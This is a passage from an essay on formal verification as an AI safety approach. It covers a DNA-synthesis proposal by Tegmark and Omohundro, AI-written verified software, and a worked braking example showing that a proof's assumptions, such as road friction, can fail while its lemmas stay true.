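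His main example is a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove that what they make is safe. Nobody knows enough biology to write the world model needed to prove that something is harmless to humans. But Tegmark and Omohundro also suggest machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If the machine must refuse every sequence on a list, the proof is about strings of letters and requires no model of the human body. The remaining risk is that the list omits something dangerous, which only biologists can judge.

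A more modest plan leaves the AI model unverified and requires proofs about the software it writes, as LARK does for kernels. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to develop verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety. He expects machine learning to keep outperforming explicit programs at some tasks, so people will still want learned models for them. He also points out that a tool that only gives advice becomes an agent once someone writes a loop that carries out its advice.

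How much we gain by moving the problem depends on where we move it. In the braking example, the proof assumes that the car can slow down at 5 m/s². If a wet road allows only 2.5 m/s², the car needs 80 metres to stop closing on the one in front. If it starts braking 45 metres away, it hits the other car at a relative speed of about 13 m/s. All three lemmas remain true, because the controller still commanded the required braking.

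Engineers can measure braking rates far more easily than they can model the effects of an unknown gene. They could repeat the proof assuming a braking rate of at least 2.5 m/s², then test how often the brakes fall short of it. The new proof would guarantee safety only for gaps of more than 80 metres at that speed. To show with 95% confidence that the brakes fall short in at most one stop in 100,000, the engineers would need about 300,000 independent test stops without a failure, on roads and in weather like those in which the car will be used.
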